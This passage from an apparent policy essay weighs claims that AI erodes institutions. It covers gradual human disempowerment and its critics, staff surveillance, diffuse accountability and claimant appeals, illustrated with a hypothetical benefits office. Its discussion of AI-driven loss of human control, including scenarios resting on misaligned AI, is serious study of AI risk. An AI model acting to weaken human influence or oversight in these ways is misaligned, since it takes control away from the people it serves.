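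To support their charge that AI isolates people, Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that creates more work for whoever receives it. About half of the recipients thought the colleague who sent it was less capable, and 42 percent thought that person was less trustworthy. This shows that bad AI work can damage relationships, but not that ordinary AI use isolates people or that isolation has made any institution worse at its job. The constitutional scholar Paul Horwitz, reviewing the essay for Jotwell, nevertheless calls this charge "probably the most indisputable" of the three.

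Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, replies that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. In the abstract of his reply, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what AI is being compared with in the claim that it destroys institutions. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer, for instance, has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Perlman disclosed that Claude was "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text".

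Horwitz thinks the comparison partly misses the point of the essay, whose value lies in treating institutions as social processes rather than machines for producing results. But Horwitz argues that people had stopped respecting institutional roles and rules well before they used AI, and describes AI as an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. If so, removing AI would not stop the decline. Hartzog and Silbey themselves acknowledge that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time.

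Hartzog and Silbey also discuss a proposal by Schmitz and Bryson for using AI in a bureaucracy without undermining it. People would remain clearly accountable, staff would be able to verify that the AI worked, and the bureaucracy would use AI only where this did not harm its legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such protections get weakened wherever people are under pressure to make money or finish quickly. This is the incentive objection again, so their prediction that AI will destroy institutions is only as certain as the claim that nobody will pay for safeguards. Their evidence supports a serious warning about training and staffing, but it does not establish that the destruction is inevitable.

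### When every procedure works and people still lose control

An audit can measure how often the benefits office's decisions break the rules, but not whether people want those rules. Suppose legislators ask AI systems what the earnings limit should be, officials use AI to draft the regulations, and the council approves them after reading an AI summary of AI-written public comments. The office then applies the regulations perfectly, and its investigators find no errors. Yet the limit might be one that few people would have chosen if they had thought about it themselves.

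This illustrates part of what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call gradual disempowerment. They argue that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without the sudden takeover that many writers on AI risk have imagined. All three have served people's interests partly because they depended on people. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and represented. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead, that reason would weaken. Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to influence policy and public opinion in ways that make them richer.

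Chin and colleagues pointed out that an organisation can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. Gradual disempowerment would be the reverse, because the office could control its caseworkers' decisions while nobody controlled the purpose of those decisions.

Routine use of AI might start to weaken human control well before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could win because they work faster, even if their output reflects human values less well, and a growing share of important work would then drift away from what people want.

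Critics doubt that this would disempower everyone. The blog post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI (AI with goals that people did not intend) or end with a few people holding most of the power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still earn income from capital they owned. The leaders of the main governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them. The post also questions why people could not respond to problems as they appeared, and suggests that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might often be good. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

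A co-author of the paper replied to a similar criticism in an online discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, those representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. Local governments in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to stop it. The co-author was unsure of this, and thought it depended on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

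Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds to these scenarios, in which each loss of influence leads to the next and nobody resists. Jedlička argues that societies reflect on what is happening to them, and that people form movements, resist and come into conflict, often because of what they expect a technology to do rather than what it has already done. People who lost their benefits would presumably object. Jedlička thinks people are unlikely to lose influence without major conflict, but doesn't claim that those who resist would win.

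Both objections make total and unnoticed disempowerment less likely, but neither is much reassurance to a claimant. If a few officials and company owners kept control, the claimant would still have lost any say in the rules. And people can respond to problems only if they notice them, which is difficult when every official measure looks fine. An office could check for this drift by asking a panel of ordinary citizens, working without AI, to decide some anonymised claims as they think right. If the panel's decisions differed more from the office's each year, the legislature would have a reason to review the rules.

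This is the only one of these objections that could make institutional control impossible even where an independent standard exists, because AI would have shaped the standard too. But so far it is an argument about where present trends might lead.

### What control costs staff and claimants

Teramind's chief product officer told Human Resources Director, "You can't govern what you can't see." An employer who takes this literally might record every screen and keystroke. Teramind would profit from that, but employers do face the temptation. Hartzog and Silbey report that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used AI to surveil federal employees. They also argue that building AI into everyday work encourages employers to micromanage people until they are miserable.

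Controlling results should require less watching of staff than controlling users does. But some of the measures that would help the benefits office, such as timing how long people read and planting errors in their drafts, are also ways of watching staff. Their effect depends largely on how the office uses the data. There are too few test drafts to rank caseworkers fairly, so the office would lose little by reporting results only for the whole team, and staff would have less reason to hide their mistakes.

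Institutional control can also leave nobody accountable. Under individual oversight, the nearest employee can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over. With many layers of checks, the caseworker can blame the auditor, the auditor can blame the supplier, and the supplier can point to the contract. Schmitz and Bryson, quoted by Hartzog and Silbey, call such structures "ethics sinks". An office could avoid this by naming one official who answers for its error rate and has the power to halt decisions.

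Rights of appeal protect claimants from both kinds of evasion, because a tribunal can correct a decision without first settling who was to blame. People who cannot appeal effectively can suffer enormous harm. Hartzog and Silbey cite the Dutch scandal in which an AI system falsely accused some 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, who had no recourse.

Appeals have a limit that more funding would not remove. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that recourse usually begins after someone has set the system's goal. A claimant can show that the office got their score wrong, but will find it much harder to argue that the office should not measure need by a score at all. That argument belongs in the public approval stage that Green proposes, before the office adopts the system.

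Through collective bargaining, a union can negotiate the time allowed per draft for all 20 caseworkers before anyone signs a faulty letter, which appeals cannot do. A caseworker who refuses alone to work at six minutes per draft risks a bad appraisal. More time would help claimants too, since caseworkers could read their claimants' files. But the union represents the staff, and might reasonably oppose test drafts or audits that claimants would want. The union and the office could agree that the office may plant as many errors in test drafts as it likes, as long as it never uses the results to discipline an individual.
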